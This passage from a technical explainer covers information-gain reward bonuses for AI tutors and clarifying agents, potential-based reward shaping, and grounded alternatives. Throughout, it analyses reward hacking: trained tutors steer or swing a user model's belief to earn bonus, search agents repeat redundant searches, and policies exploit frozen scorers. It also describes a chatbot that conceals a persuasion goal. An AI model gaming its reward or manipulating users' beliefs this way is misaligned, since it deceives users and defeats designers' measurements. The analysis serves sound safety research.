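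CURIO's fixed label is closest to scoring by the user's initial preferences. This protects the story-lover from conversion, but it can lock people into preferences they would have outgrown. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that the client would later have questioned.

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem. In the tutor's case, conversion increases total reward only if the course lasts at least eight lessons, so a tutor that planned over a shorter period would stick to stories. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon encourages clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and loses the user's trust later.

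The paper also proposes a safeguard, unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose the student would otherwise read a textbook worth 0.1 per lesson, or 1.0 over ten lessons, whatever the student's tastes. Ten story lessons are worth 6.0 to the original student and 2.0 to the converted one, while ten hands-on lessons are worth 2.0 and 9.0. Both plans pass, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them. When preferences conflict more sharply, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

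### Teaching and manipulation

A rule against changing users would forbid much of what users want from a tutor or therapist. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of such systems, and Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A student who loves stories might be glad that a tutor insisted on one experiment. Carroll and colleagues also show that influence can seem welcome in one situation and objectionable in another with the same mathematical structure, so the designer needs information that the rewards do not contain.

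One test of the influence is whether it survives disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK and a chatbot instructed to persuade them and conceal that goal. Showing some participants those instructions before the conversation reduced the chatbot's effect on their attitudes, so part of its influence depended on people not knowing its purpose. A similar test of a tutor could be to tell students that it is trying to interest them in hands-on work. The test is imperfect, since a warning might also make people resist good arguments.

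Hewitt and colleagues instead compare the changes with those produced by deliberative polls, a process many people consider fair. In these polls, a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts. Across the 65 proposals, opinions after talking to a model tended to move in the same direction as they had in earlier deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern. However, deliberation had brought participants' opinions closer together, while the conversations with models left them slightly further apart. Hewitt and colleagues caution that a model could move opinions in the same direction by very different means, and advise against training models to match the polls.

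For the tutor, a more direct test is whether the change helps the student learn. A designer could compare students' results on an independent exam and ask them later whether they approve of how the tutor changed their tastes. An information-gain bonus rewards the tutor for making the student more predictable, whether or not the student learns anything or approves of the change. Asking later matters because first impressions can mislead. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session.

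## Paying only for net change in belief

InfoGain rewards every change in belief, even one that only reverses the previous change. Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the same problem in the 1990s. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles and never arrived.

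The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away exactly what it earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to every step:

F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, riding in a full circle returns the bicycle to the same potential, so the shaping rewards add up to zero.

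### Why the intermediate terms cancel

The return multiplies the reward on step t by γᵗ. Over three steps, the shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The term γΦ₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ₂. The same happens over any number of steps N:

Σ γᵗ(Fₜ) = γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀

The starting potential Φ₀ is the same whatever the agent does. If the interaction never ends and the potential is bounded, γᴺΦ_N shrinks to zero as N grows. The shaping reward then changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ₀, so the best policy stays the best. This only works if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the return.

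Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would need to know something about that environment to be sure.

A shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can help only by letting the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers agents that keep a running estimate of how much return each action will bring. An agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't but has the potential added to its initial estimates. The shaping reward therefore acts like a first guess, which speeds up learning if it is good and otherwise misleads the agent until experience corrects it.

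### From states to beliefs

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) extended the method to agents that cannot see the full state by making the potential a function of the agent's belief. They tested it on a planning problem in which a robot explores a grid of rocks. The robot earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead leaves to collect the certain reward. With a potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving, the robot stayed longer and earned much more.

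Wan and colleagues cite this extension to justify their three "Diff" rewards. DiffEnt uses the negative entropy of the user model's belief as its potential, Φ(b) = −H(b), which gives the reward H(b) − γH(b′).

In the ten-turn conversation with the swinging belief, with γ = 1, the first move from 50% to 90% still earns 0.368 nats. Each of the nine swings between 90% and 10% earns zero, because the two beliefs have the same entropy. The total is 0.368 nats, compared with 16.2 under InfoGain. If the belief fell only to 50%, the tutor would lose 0.368 nats and regain them when the belief rose back to 90%.

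The cancellation holds for any sequence of beliefs, even if they don't follow Bayes' rule, so the tutor gains nothing from swings in belief, whether it causes them with leading questions, confusing text or anything else. But the designer has to keep the negative rewards. Ozolcer and Bae's health coach received a bonus when entropy fell and no penalty when it rose, the same flaw as in the bicycle's reward.

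Rewarding only net change in belief also removes most of the incentive to prolong a conversation. With γ = 1, the total reward is H(b₀) − H(b_N), which depends only on the initial and final beliefs, however many turns the conversation takes. Once the user model assigns 90% probability to one hypothesis, another turn of small talk adds no reward.

With discounting, a turn that doesn't change the belief can still earn a small reward. Wan and colleagues used γ = 0.95, at which a turn that leaves the belief at 90% earns 0.325 − 0.95 × 0.325, or 0.016 nats. Multiplied by their weight of 9.0, this is about 0.15, compared with 8.1 from Acc without its offset. The sign of this reward depends on an arbitrary constant in the potential. Adding ln 2, so that the potential is never negative, would turn the reward into a penalty of about the same size.

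### The potential left over at the end

A conversation in CURIO's education task lasts at most ten turns, which is too few for the term γᴺΦ_N to shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the best policy, because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends.

In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in either of two places. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If both are one step away, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The agent prefers the place with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

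Setting the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in solves this. Grześ had earlier proposed a different correction, giving no shaping reward on the last step. That fails because the agent can still gain from a high potential on the step before. In a ten-turn conversation, withholding the bonus on the tenth turn would reward the tutor for removing the user model's uncertainty by the ninth.

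Grześ also points out that Eck and colleagues' guarantee for a limited horizon holds only as the horizon approaches infinity. The term left over at a finite horizon helps a planner because it stands in for rewards beyond the last step the planner considers. It helped the robot that stayed to check the rocks in this way. But when a policy is being trained, there are no rewards after the last step, so the same term rewards the policy for finishing in a state with a high potential.

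With negative entropy as the potential, the leftover term rewards the tutor for finishing with a user model that has little uncertainty, whether or not the model is right. The table gives the total bonus for a student who prefers stories, with an initial belief of 50% and γ = 1.

| What happens in the conversation | InfoGain | DiffEnt | DiffEnt with the last potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
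| The belief never moves | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One question raises "stories" to 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| The tutor steers the belief to 99% hands-on | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| The belief swings for nine turns and ends at 10% stories | 16.2 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

The last column is constant because a potential of zero corresponds to perfect certainty, so on the final turn the tutor receives a bonus equal to the remaining entropy. A tutor that learned nothing gets 0.693 nats at the end, while one that asked the question gets 0.368 early and 0.325 at the end. The bonus can still guide the tutor during training by arriving sooner after a good question, but its total no longer favours learning, steering or swinging.

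Wan and colleagues' formulas do not include this correction. With their discount factor and weight, ending a ten-turn conversation with the user model 99% sure instead of 50% sure adds as much reward as an extra 5.4 points on the reward model's score for the finished lesson. The strength of that incentive depends on the scale of those scores.

This leftover reward may be one reason why the teachers trained with DiffEnt steered their students, even though DiffEnt has the potential-based form. This is an inference from the algebra that Wan and colleagues did not test. It explains why certainty was rewarded, but not why a teacher would prefer steering to asking. The leftover reward can also discourage a teacher from correcting a wrong belief. If the user model is 90% sure of the wrong type and the conversation is about to end, a question that brings the belief back to 50% reduces the teacher's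 reward by 0.368 nats.

The leftover term is more harmful because the user model does not follow Bayes' rule. If the posterior were exact, the term would still reward the teacher too much for asking questions, but only when the teacher learned something. Since the teacher's own sentences can persuade the user model, the teacher can get the same reward by steering it.

Imperfect training is another possible cause, because the theorem describes the best policy and training may stop well before reaching it. A teacher could learn to steer early in training and never unlearn it. How Wan and colleagues chose the final model could also have contributed. From the versions saved during the first 30,000 training steps, they picked several with the highest intrinsic rewards, then kept the one with the best conversation quality. For DiffEnt, selecting by intrinsic reward favours versions that leave the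 user model certain.

Setting the last potential to zero and retraining would help separate these causes. If the steering stopped, the leftover term was probably responsible.

### When the best policy should change

The correction would have a drawback in Education Dialogue, where the task reward does not depend on the student's preferred style. If the bonus left the best policy unchanged, a fully trained teacher would go back to whatever style the reward model scored highest and use it with every student.

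Wan and colleagues expect the shaping reward to preserve the best policy, but they also hope it will make the teacher personalise its teaching in a task that does not reward personalisation. These cannot both be true of a fully trained teacher. The leftover term, unfinished training or both must have influenced the teachers that did adapt.

In Exercise Recommendation, the task reward depends on the user's type, so the two aims agree, and the choice of bonus made little difference. The three potential-based rewards led to the right recommendation for 84% to 87.5% of users, compared with 82% for Ent and 84% for Acc. Each figure comes from 200 conversations, so the gap between 82% and 87.5% is only 11 successes and could be chance. DiffEnt did as well as Acc, although only Acc uses the user's true type. With a potential-based bonus, the task reward still determines which policy is best, which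 works well if the task reward measures what the designer wants.

### Potentials over everything the agent has observed

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends potentials from beliefs to the agent's entire experience. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) treats learning as part of the problem. Its state contains the agent's physical situation and everything the agent has observed so far, and a potential can depend on any of it.

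This makes it possible to ask what a piece of information is worth. In one of the paper's examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where each meal is worth 21. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of offering meals worth 150, and each move between the plants reduces the total by 5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever earns 420. Checking the bush earns 600 on average, because the caterpillar can come back if the bush turns out to be empty. Many learning algorithms act as if they will never revise their current plan. A caterpillar that did the same would value moving to the bush for good at 280, which is less than 420, so it would never go.

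A bonus for information can correct this mistake. But information gain measures how much the agent learns, not how useful that knowledge is. Lidayan and colleagues warn that such a bonus can distract an agent in an environment with many irrelevant things to learn.

Lidayan and colleagues' main theorem extends Ng and colleagues' result to BAMDPs. An added reward leaves the best way of learning unchanged in every possible BAMDP if and only if it equals a discounted new potential minus the old one. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, had already used such potentials to speed up planning, but Lidayan and colleagues note that they did not prove the theorem for BAMDPs.

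The theorem needs a limit on the potential, because almost any bonus has the required form if the potential can depend on the whole history. If γ = 1 and the potential is the running total of the KL bonuses, each turn's bonus equals the rise in the potential, so InfoGain qualifies. For the swinging belief, the final potential would be 16.2 nats. The proof cancels terms over an infinite sequence of steps and drops the last potential, which is valid only if its discounted value goes to zero. The protection therefore comes from what happens to the last potential, not from the form of the reward by itself.

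Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a gambling machine with two arms, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The better arm changes from game to game, and the player has ten pulls per game. They used meta-reinforcement learning, training a neural network over many games so that it would learn how to find the better arm within each one. An untrained player switches arms too often, so they set the potential to the number of times the player had pulled whichever arm paid out first, then to zero after the tenth pull.

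The shaped players learned to stop switching sooner and still reached the best strategy. Players that received the same count directly as a bonus stuck with the first arm that gave a reward, even if it was the bad one, and never reached the best strategy. Both results are averages over ten training runs.

CURIO has the same structure as the gambling experiment. The student changes with each conversation, as the machine changes with each game, and the policy has to learn about the student before the conversation ends. The experiment therefore suggests that setting the last potential to zero is practical in a task of this kind, though a game with two arms is far simpler than a lesson.

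### Potentials that never fall

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent faces the same environment in every episode and keeps what it has learned. For example, a robot exploring a building remembers the floor plan from one day to the next. A tutor that teaches one student for a year and keeps its notes is in a similar position. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode would therefore treat knowledge the agent can still use as worthless.

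Lidayan and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case, which requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall, whatever the agent observes. Over one episode, the shaping rewards again cancel except for the first and last potentials, and only the last depends on the policy. Because the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from the bonus, so the policy with the highest shaped return is also very close to the best under the real reward. The proof assumes all episodes have the same length. If an episode can end early, the designer has to add the shaping rewards the agent would have received in the remaining steps.

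In a simple example, only one of 100 levers gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, which never falls and stops at 100. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the rewarding one. Agents rewarded for varying their recent choices kept leaving that lever to collect more bonus.

The larger experiment uses Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to escape. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. The researchers compared three ways of encouraging it to climb:

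- A bonus for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley made it climb higher at first, but it then learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus.
- With the same distance as the potential, the best policy stayed the same, but the car learned no faster. It had to give back the reward each time it rolled downhill, which it must do to build up speed.
- With the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, the car lost nothing by rolling back. It learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus and did not avoid it.

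Lidayan and colleagues smoothed the record distance because the car sometimes sets a record by luck that it can't yet repeat. The smoothed record still never falls.

They also list information gain among the bonuses that naturally fit this theorem. However, the theorem requires a potential that never falls in any possible history, and negative entropy can fall. When a contradictory answer moves the tutor's belief from 90% back to 50%, for example, the potential drops by 0.368 nats. Bayes' rule ensures only that certainty does not fall on average.

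The exception may do little harm if the posterior is exact. The limit on honest learning means that the expected increases in certainty must eventually become small, which suggests that a weaker version of the theorem would hold on average. But if the tutor can move the belief at will, the changes need not shrink. The tutor would still have a reason to end each lesson with high certainty in its user model, however many lessons it had given.

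The running total of KL bonuses has the opposite defect. It never falls, but it has no upper limit if the tutor can keep moving the belief, so the tutor can collect bonuses forever.

A designer could satisfy both conditions by copying the Mountain Car solution and rewarding only increases in the greatest certainty reached so far. The swinging belief would then yield 0.368 nats only once, and an honest contradiction would bring no penalty. But a tutor that pushed the user model to 99% certainty about the wrong type would earn 0.637 nats and have almost nothing left to gain from discovering the truth. The theorem implies only that this bonus stops influencing the tutor in the long run. If the record reset with each new student, the tutor could earn the bonus in every conversation.

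### Taking the bonus back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that works with almost any bonus. The agent receives the bonus normally until the last step of the episode, when the designer subtracts the total bonus received, adjusted for discounting. The paper proves that this does not change which policies are best, as long as the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions.

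For the swinging belief, InfoGain would add 14.4 nats to the tutor's reward over the first nine turns and subtract 14.4 on the tenth, so the tutor would gain nothing overall. The designer would not need to find a suitable potential first.

Subtracting all the bonuses at the last step creates a large penalty there, so during training the agent may learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus from the bonus at each step so that the final correction is close to zero on average.

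They compared the versions in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned a bonus for visiting places it had seldom visited in that episode. An episode ended after 640 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. The table shows two of their three settings, which differ in the size of the bonus and slightly in the discount factor.

| Bonus | Small bonus: training steps needed | Small bonus: steps to the goal | Large bonus: training steps needed | Large bonus: steps to the goal |
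|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not learn | 634.8 |
| Paid and kept | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Paid and taken back | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not learn | 634.7 |
| Paid and taken back, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With the large bonus, the normalised version learned almost five times faster than the ordinary version and found shorter routes. With the small bonus, the ordinary version was slightly faster. The version without normalisation failed completely in the harder setting. The proof covers that version too, but it concerns only the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it. The paper's significance tests compare episodes from the end of training, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

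In a second environment, where the agent walks along a cliff, the ordinary bonus distracted the agent so much that it did not reach the goal. An agent with the normalised bonus did as well as one with no bonus. On a longer cliff, none of the agents learned a stable route in the time allowed.

The method works partly because the agent is slow to learn that the bonus is later subtracted. Forbes and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent explores in pursuit of the bonus early in training and stops pursuing it later. They suspect that in the easier setting, the agent sometimes learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task. In a ten-turn conversation, the subtraction comes much sooner after the agent receives the bonus, so a tutor might learn to ignore the bonus even earlier. That would weaken the incentive to ask questions as well as the incentive to manipulate.

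Lidayan and colleagues object that cancelling the bonus is inappropriate for a potential that measures the value of information, because what the agent observed does not lose all its value when the episode ends. The objection is a good one for the robot in the building and for the tutor that keeps its notes. It is much weaker for CURIO, where the next conversation brings a different student and knowledge of the last one has no further use. Lidayan and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their gambling experiment, where they set the final potential to zero because the player can earn nothing more from that machine.

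A designer can also choose when to subtract the bonus. In the October 2024 extension of their work, Forbes and colleagues describe Generalized Reward Matching, a broader family of corrections, and prove that it includes every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies. In their test environments, some of these corrections did better than subtracting the whole bonus on the last step.

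## Paying only for movement towards the true type

A potential-based bonus that uses negative entropy as its potential still rewards a tutor for leaving the user model confident but wrong. Grounded rewards avoid this by comparing the belief with the student's real type, which the designer of a simulated student knows. The only CURIO teacher that beat the standard one on both personalisation and quality used a grounded reward called DiffLogAcc. Its value is the change in the logarithm of the true type's probability, so a rise from 50% to 90% gives a reward of 0.588 and a fall from 50% to 10% gives a penalty of 1.609.

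### What honest learning earns

An honest tutor loses nothing, on average, when the designer replaces InfoGain with DiffLogAcc. Suppose the user model is calibrated, so that 90% of the students it rates as 90% likely to prefer stories really do. After an answer, each type u is then the true one with probability b′(u). With γ = 1, the average of DiffLogAcc over the types is

Σ b′(u) [ln b′(u) − ln b(u)] = KL(b′ ‖ b)

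The right-hand side is InfoGain. The equality holds for each individual answer, even a contradictory one that lowers the belief that the student prefers stories from 90% back to 50%. For that answer, InfoGain is 0.511 nats whichever the student prefers, while DiffLogAcc is 1.609 if the student prefers hands-on work and −0.588 if the student prefers stories. Both preferences are now equally likely, so the average DiffLogAcc is also 0.511.

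The rewards differ when the belief is wrong. Let q(u) be the true share of type u among students whose conversations have gone the same way. Then

average DiffLogAcc = KL(q ‖ b) − KL(q ‖ b′)

The tutor earns a reward only if the new belief is closer to q than the old one. If the two types are equally common, a belief of 50% hands-on is already correct, and a tutor that pushes every belief from there to 90% loses an average of 0.511 nats. Swinging the belief back and forth doesn't help, because the gains and losses cancel. The ten-turn conversation that earned 16.2 nats from InfoGain ends with the belief at 10% stories, so DiffLogAcc gives it −1.609 nats with a story-lover and 0.588 with a hands-on student.

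### Linear and logarithmic rewards

DiffAcc, the linear version, rewards the rise in the probability itself. The difference between the two versions matters because of a property statisticians look for in scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known. *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) calls a rule proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is a strictly proper score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) uses this score to derive Shannon entropy and mutual information, which also appear in the limit on honest bonuses.

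The plain probability is not a proper score, because a forecaster can raise their average score by overstating their confidence. A forecaster who is rightly 90% sure averages 0.82 by reporting 90% and 0.90 by reporting 100%. CURIO does not train the user model to raise this score, but the policy can influence the user model's belief. Under DiffAcc, a tutor that has heard one honest answer could earn more reward by repeating it emphatically until the user model is 99% sure.

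The table gives average rewards when the two types are equally common. The last column uses the quadratic score, 2b(u*) − Σ b(u)², which is strictly proper and, unlike the logarithm, has a lower limit.

| What the tutor does | DiffAcc | DiffLogAcc | Rise in quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the 90% reliable question | 0.320 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| Then talks the user model up from 90% to 99% | 0.072 | −0.144 | −0.016 |
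| Pushes every belief from 50% to 90% hands-on without asking | 0 | −0.511 | −0.320 |

On average, DiffAcc neither rewards nor penalizes steering. In Education Dialogue, the teacher trained with DiffLogAcc beat the one trained with DiffAcc in 65% of comparisons on personalisation and 81% on quality. This fits the theory, but Wan and colleagues gave both rewards the same weight and the logarithm produces larger numbers, so scale could also explain the gap.

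The logarithmic score has a practical advantage when there are too many possible answers to list. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) states that it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. With only two types, every proper score meets this condition, because one probability determines the other. The quadratic score needs the whole distribution, which is easy to obtain for eight exercise strategies but not for every possible answer to an open question.

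The main drawback of the logarithm is that one confident mistake can outweigh many good turns. Wan and colleagues soften the user model's beliefs by dividing its raw scores by 5 before converting them to probabilities. With two types, a probability of 99% becomes 71.5%. This limits the damage from overconfidence but would distort the reward if the model were already calibrated.

Setting negative rewards to zero is riskier, because an agent could in principle profit from a belief that keeps falling and recovering, as with the health coach's bonus. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* does this in its game of Twenty Questions, but the trained agents did not show this pattern. They repeated fewer questions as training went on, and the larger one won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for an agent trained without the bonus. However, the paper also penalized repetition and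 long games, and an agent that asks yes-or-no questions about a fixed word has few ways to get evidence that lowers its belief and then raises it again.

### Search agents and known answers

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the logarithmic reward to an agent that answers factual questions by searching the web. In this method, IGPO, the known correct answer replaces the user type. After each search, the training program computes the probability that the agent's own language model assigns to the correct answer, given the transcript so far. The reward is the increase in the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). The agent never sees the correct answer during its search. On the last turn, it receives an outcome reward for the overlap between its answer and the correct one.

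Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, and tested them on seven sets of questions. The table gives the average overlap with the correct answers, out of 100.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The best competing search agent scored 53.9. Replacing log probability with plain probability lowered IGPO's average by less than a point at either size.

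Part of the benefit may come from making rewards vary between attempts, rather than from information. The training method compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing if all of them receive the same reward, as happens when every attempt fails. Any bonus that varies between attempts gives the model something to learn from. *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar reward for agents that read documents, suggests that this variation is essential and that a simpler heuristic might work as well. IGPO's larger gain on the smaller model, which fails more often, is consistent with that explanation.

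Wang and colleagues conclude that their reward is not subject to hacking, because the agent trained on information gain alone did not collapse. The lack of collapse rules out only the worst failures. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) rebuilt IGPO and three other methods in one code base and found a milder problem. IGPO's agent made 3 searches per question, while an agent trained only on its final answers made 2. About 40% of the documents IGPO's agent retrieved had already appeared in its earlier searches, compared with 4% for the other agent.

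The extra searching did not reliably improve accuracy. The agent trained only on final answers did better in four of five combinations of model and search format, by 0.4 to 15.8 percentage points. IGPO did worst on a model without instruction training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a model's probabilities are too noisy to show whether a search helped.

They attribute the redundant searches to failed attempts, in which the information reward dominates because the outcome reward is close to zero. IGPO's reward rescaling could add to this. Without rescaling, a search that changes nothing would earn no reward, but IGPO subtracts the average gain across all attempts at a question and divides by the standard deviation. On a hard question where searches mislead the agent, the average gain might be −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A search that changes nothing then earns (0 + 0.2)/0.4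 = 0.5, and the agent can earn this again by repeating the search.

### The right type without useful learning

A grounded reward shows that the belief moved towards the truth, but not that the agent's question caused the move. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask customers for missing details when another agent's attempt at a task fails. The reward was the rise in the log probability of the customer's true goal. They report that if the simulated customer reveals the goal in reply to any generic question, the model tends to exploit this and does not learn to ask good questions. They therefore trained it with a simulated customer that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

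After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2. The average success rate was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without any clarifying questions, a gain of about two tasks in each of two test sets. Deng and colleagues report that success fell to 12.8% when they rewarded the final log probability without subtracting the earlier one. That result is puzzling, because their method compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where the earlier probability is the same for all of them and cancels out. The difference may be due to variation between training runs.

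The tutor can also earn a grounded reward by correcting the user model's inaccurate starting estimate of students' preferences. Suppose 80% of students prefer stories but the user model starts at 50%. A tutor that opens every lesson with "I know you love stories" might move the belief to 80%, which would earn it an average of 0.193 nats without learning anything about the individual student. Starting the user model from the correct proportions would remove this reward.

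A search agent has a similar shortcut if it already remembers the answer. Writing the answer down in its reasoning makes the correct answer more probable, whether or not the search found anything. Two methods try to isolate the contribution of the evidence:

- *IG-Search* (2026) compares the correct answer's log probability given the retrieved documents with its average given randomly chosen ones.
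- CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026) introduce in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, scores the conversation with and without the user's latest reply. The agent's question appears in both versions, so the agent earns nothing for what the question alone conveys.

CIGAsk's comparison would stop the tutor from earning reward by announcing the student's preference. The comparison cannot show whether a question was necessary, so Li and colleagues separately reward the model for asking when a request is ambiguous and penalize it for asking when the request is clear. On a set of questions about financial tables, their larger model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones.

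Even if the teacher asks a good question, it may not use the answer. By the third turn, the user model could identify the student's preferred style with over 90% accuracy from conversations with DiffAcc's teacher, compared with about 70% for the standard teacher. (The standard teacher's figure is above chance largely because students often stated their preference unprompted.) Yet DiffAcc's teacher won only 57% of comparisons on personalisation and 28% on quality. The bonus ends once the user model's belief is correct, and the task reward doesn't depend on the student's style, so neither does much to reward adapting the lesson.

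### Where the labels come from

The designer of a simulated student can assign the true type, but IGPO relies on published question sets with answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this reliance limits the method in open-ended settings.

Even a published answer can be a poor target when a question has more than one correct answer. For the training question of who wrote *Childhood*, the recorded answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a book of the same title by Nathalie Sarraute, which is also correct, but received an information reward of −0.81. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous questions like this are the main reason IGPO did worse than ordinary training on 3.6% of test questions. A tutor would face the same problem with a student who likes both stories and experiments but is labelled as liking only one.

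Fixed categories also determine which questions the agent is rewarded for asking. If the student has misunderstood the previous lesson, discovering this earns the tutor no bonus, because it doesn't change the probability of "stories". The agent may also ask little about distinctions that matter for only a few users. In Exercise Recommendation, CURIO's agent learned to ask whether users were introverted or extroverted, but never learned to ask about motivation, which separates only two of the eight strategies.

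The clicks that Wan and colleagues suggest as labels for real users are noisy, and the logarithmic reward is sensitive to noise. For example, a click might match the student's real preference 80% of the time. If the tutor asks its 90% reliable question, the user model correctly assigns 90% probability to one preference, but the click will match that preference only 74% of the time. The average reward then falls from 0.368 nats to 0.017. If the user model learns to predict clicks instead, it will assign 74% and the tutor will again earn a sensible reward, but the reward will be for learning what the student clicks on rather than what the student prefers.

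A designer could reduce the tutor's influence on the clicks by using choices that students made before they met the tutor, but the students' preferences may have changed since then.

### Rewards without a label

Some methods from 2026 don't use the true answer. *CLAIM* (2026) replaces it with agreement among language models. Several models answer a user's request before and after a simulated reply to a clarifying question, and the method groups answers that mean the same thing. It then selects the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups and uses it as training data. This is similar to DiffEnt and has the same weakness, because a question gets the highest possible score if the simulated reply leads every model to the same misunderstanding.

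*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) replaces the label with a prediction of how the user would respond. Its method, REVOIR, estimates whether asking a question would be more valuable than answering immediately. When asking carries no penalty and certain other conditions hold, the difference in value equals the expected information gain. But in general, a question has value only if the reply could improve the answer, so the agent has no reason to collect irrelevant facts about the user. The estimate depends on REVOIR's own model of the user. In the experiments, this model used a different language model from the simulated user. An error in REVOIR's user model could make a useless question look valuable, and there is no true label to correct it.

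*InfoPO* uses neither agreement nor a predicted user, and rewards the agent when a reply changes what it is likely to do next.

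## Separating the agent from the measurement

A designer can also change how the training program measures learning by choosing which model holds the belief, what input that model receives, and which of the agent's actions earn the bonus. Some of these designs don't need a true label for the user.

### A user model that training leaves alone

CURIO's policy and user model are separate networks, and only the policy changes during training. Training therefore cannot alter the user model's output for a given transcript.

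Other methods use the same network to act and to measure what it has learned. The search method IGPO computes its reward from the policy's own probabilities. Deng and colleagues do the same for clarifying questions, because they want the reward to reflect what the policy itself has learned from a reply. They block gradients through the probability calculation, so no update directly adjusts the scores. But the same weights produce both the questions and the scores, so an update that changes the questions also changes the scores.

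Such a policy could in principle earn more by becoming less certain before the customer answers. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the probability before the answer fluctuated only mildly, while the gap between it and the probability after the answer tended to widen. That makes this exploit unlikely, but part of the gain could still come from the scorer getting better at reading replies rather than from better questions. Li and colleagues' CIGAsk avoids this ambiguity by scoring replies with a frozen reference model.

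Freezing a model also preserves its mistakes. The steering and the sharp shifts in Education Dialogue both happened with a frozen user model. CURIO trained for up to 30,000 steps with a batch size of 16, so if each item in a batch was one conversation, the policy had up to 480,000 attempts to find words that mislead the same user model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that policies exploit regions where a reward model is overconfident but wrong. It describes one remedy, Cooper, which updates the policy and the reward model together.

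The equivalent for CURIO would be to retrain the user model on the current policy's conversations, labelled with the simulated students' true types. The user model could then learn that a teacher's insistence is weak evidence about the student's type. This is an inference, since Wan and colleagues did not try it.

### What the user model reads

In Education Dialogue, the user model's prompt contains two worked examples, followed by both the teacher's and the student's lines. In one example, the student asks for something practical, the teacher objects that there is too much material to cover, and the correct answer is "hands-on activities". The prompt already shows that the student's wishes count for more than the teacher's plans, but the teachers trained with DiffEnt still learned to steer.

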